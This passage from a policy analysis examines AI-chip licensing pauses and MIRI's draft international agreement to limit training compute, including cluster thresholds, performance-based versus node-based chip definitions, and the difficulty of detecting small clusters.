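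A licensing pause would probably strengthen this effect, because buyers would know that a licensed chip might stop working at any time, while Huawei's Ascend chips would not. Huawei would also gain customers who previously preferred Nvidia. McGuire reports that American cloud companies invest seven times as much in AI data centres as their Chinese competitors, mainly because Chinese companies can't get enough chips. If American companies could no longer use their chips, some of that money might go elsewhere.

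Huawei already sells everything it can make, so extra demand would do little for it until its suppliers expanded. SMIC would still lack EUV machines, and China's memory makers would still need years to add capacity. Epoch AI says the cycle of improvement is just beginning, and Chinese labs still use Nvidia hardware when they can get it. Even in Epoch's optimistic scenario, Huawei's output in 2030 is below Nvidia's in 2026.

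The reward therefore depends on how long the pause lasts. If it ended after a year or two, the licensed chips would come back on and the outsider would lose most of its relative gain in hardware, although it would keep any models it had trained. But if a 90% cut lasted until 2030, one year of Huawei's production in the optimistic scenario would be three to four times the 4 million H100-equivalents left running elsewhere. The objection is much stronger against a halt lasting decades, such as the one Scher and colleagues propose, than against Buterin's pause of one or two years.

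The proposed agreement would try to make membership more attractive than staying out. Members could keep making and using AI chips under supervision, but would normally refuse to sell outsiders the chips or the equipment to make, test or package them. That restriction covers much more than EUV machines and could slow older-node factories as their tools wore out. If an outsider tried to build superintelligence, members would impose sanctions and could eventually take direct action to stop it. These measures might work against a small state, but they would be risky against a nuclear power that makes its own chips.

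### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would cover all large groups of AI chips, whether they were made at 3nm or 14nm. The United States and China would both be founding members with veto power. China's membership would change the calculations for a pause more than any technical measure, because it would bring Huawei's output under the agreement and leave only weaker actors outside it.

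The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a five-hundredth of the Grok 4 run, and requires inspectors to approve runs above 10^22 FLOP. The limit on further training is 10^23 FLOP for models that existed when the agreement began. Within 120 days, owners would have to put any cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s at a declared site, where inspectors could monitor it. Smaller groups of chips could stay where they were, provided nobody linked them to get around the limit.

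The threshold of 16 follows from the limits on training. With FP8 and 50% utilisation, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Eighty 16-gigabyte V100s, which are made on an older node, have as much memory as 16 H100s and so fall just within the threshold. They don't support FP8, and would need more than six years to reach 10^24 FLOP at the same utilisation.

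Inspectors would also monitor the factories that make logic chips and high-bandwidth memory, and the plants that package them. If inspectors couldn't track a factory's output, the factory would have to stop making AI chips. The same rule would apply to SMIC's 7nm lines and TSMC's 3nm lines.

Hardware licences play only a small part in the draft agreement. Scher and colleagues don't think current chips are secure enough for remote control, and they cite a 2024 estimate that robust locks would take two to five years to develop. They would start with on-site inspectors. They also suggest an optional licensing scheme in which every new chip would need regular approval from several members. If a country withdrew from the agreement, the others could stop approving its chips.

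The main objection is that the agreement needs the consent of the country with the most to gain from staying out. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in 2025 to accept such a halt. The threshold would also need to fall as algorithms improved. If they became three times as efficient each year, a limit of 16 H100s would have to drop below two after two years to have the same effect. The draft therefore bans research into more efficient training, better AI chips and better ways to manufacture them, which is much more intrusive than a lock on industrial hardware.

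A less demanding agreement could set a higher threshold. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents. At 50% utilisation in FP8, 10,000 H100s would take about 19 months to complete the Grok 4 run. A threshold at that level would require far fewer inspections and still make it hard to repeat that run secretly on a single unmonitored cluster during a short pause. But it would do little to stop smaller runs that became dangerous as algorithms improved, which is why MIRI's limit is much lower.

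### Limits by performance and limits by node

A rule can cover older chips without mentioning process nodes if it sets limits by total processing performance (TPP, peak speed times bits per operation), as the US rule on remote access does. The draft sets the computing limit for a cluster at 253,184 TPP, the total for 16 H100s, and the memory limit at 1,280 gigabytes. The table shows how many chips of each kind would exceed either limit.

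| Chip | Process | TPP per chip | Chips to exceed the computing limit | Chips to exceed the memory limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (80 GB) | 4nm class | 15,824 | 17 | 17 |
| Ascend 910C (128 GB) | 7nm class | 12,480 | 21 | 11 |
| Ascend 950DT (144 GB) | SMIC N+3 | 8,000 | 32 | 9 |
| A100 (40 GB) | 7nm | 4,992 | 51 | 33 |
| V100 (16 GB) | 12nm | 2,000 | 127 | 81 |
| K20X | 28nm | 128 | about 2,000 | – |
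| Car microcontroller | 28nm | 4 | about 66,000 | – |

The microcontroller's score is based on ChinaTalk's speed figure for a typical automotive chip. A rule that covered everything at 28nm or below would treat the microcontroller, which is useless for training, like the K20X. A rule that stopped at 7nm would miss the V100 and any new 14nm accelerator. Node names are also poor legal definitions, since each foundry chooses its own.

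American export controls already use performance limits. McGuire explains that the original 2022 rule covered chips at least as capable as the A100. A limit of about 5,000 TPP per chip would cover both Ascend chips in the table but not the V100, and a manufacturer could avoid it by selling a larger number of weaker chips. A limit on a cluster's total performance closes that loophole.

According to ChinaTalk, John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House committee on competition with China, has proposed going further with a rolling limit that would keep China's total AI computing below 10% of America's. The limit would also cover large numbers of weak chips, but the United States could enforce it only through export controls, because it cannot limit how many Ascend chips Huawei makes.

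MIRI's draft still contains a node limit. It defines AI chips as a subset of "advanced" chips, those made at 28nm or below, so an accelerator made at 40nm would escape the cluster rule if an inspector read the definition literally. Few outsiders would want to accept the penalty at 40nm, but defining AI chips by performance alone would easily close the gap. TPP measures peak rates and ignores utilisation, so it overstates what an outsider can do with older chips. For a training limit, that is a safer error than understating it.

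Enforcement is hardest close to the limit. Including servers, a cluster of 127 V100s would draw about 66 kW, nearly three times the roughly 24 kW drawn by 16 H100s, but neither cluster would show up in satellite images. Scher and colleagues expect that clusters below 100 H100-equivalents may be quite difficult to find, and they allow two years to register the smallest ones. Until then, inspectors would have to rely mainly on sales records, informants and owners who chose to declare their chips.
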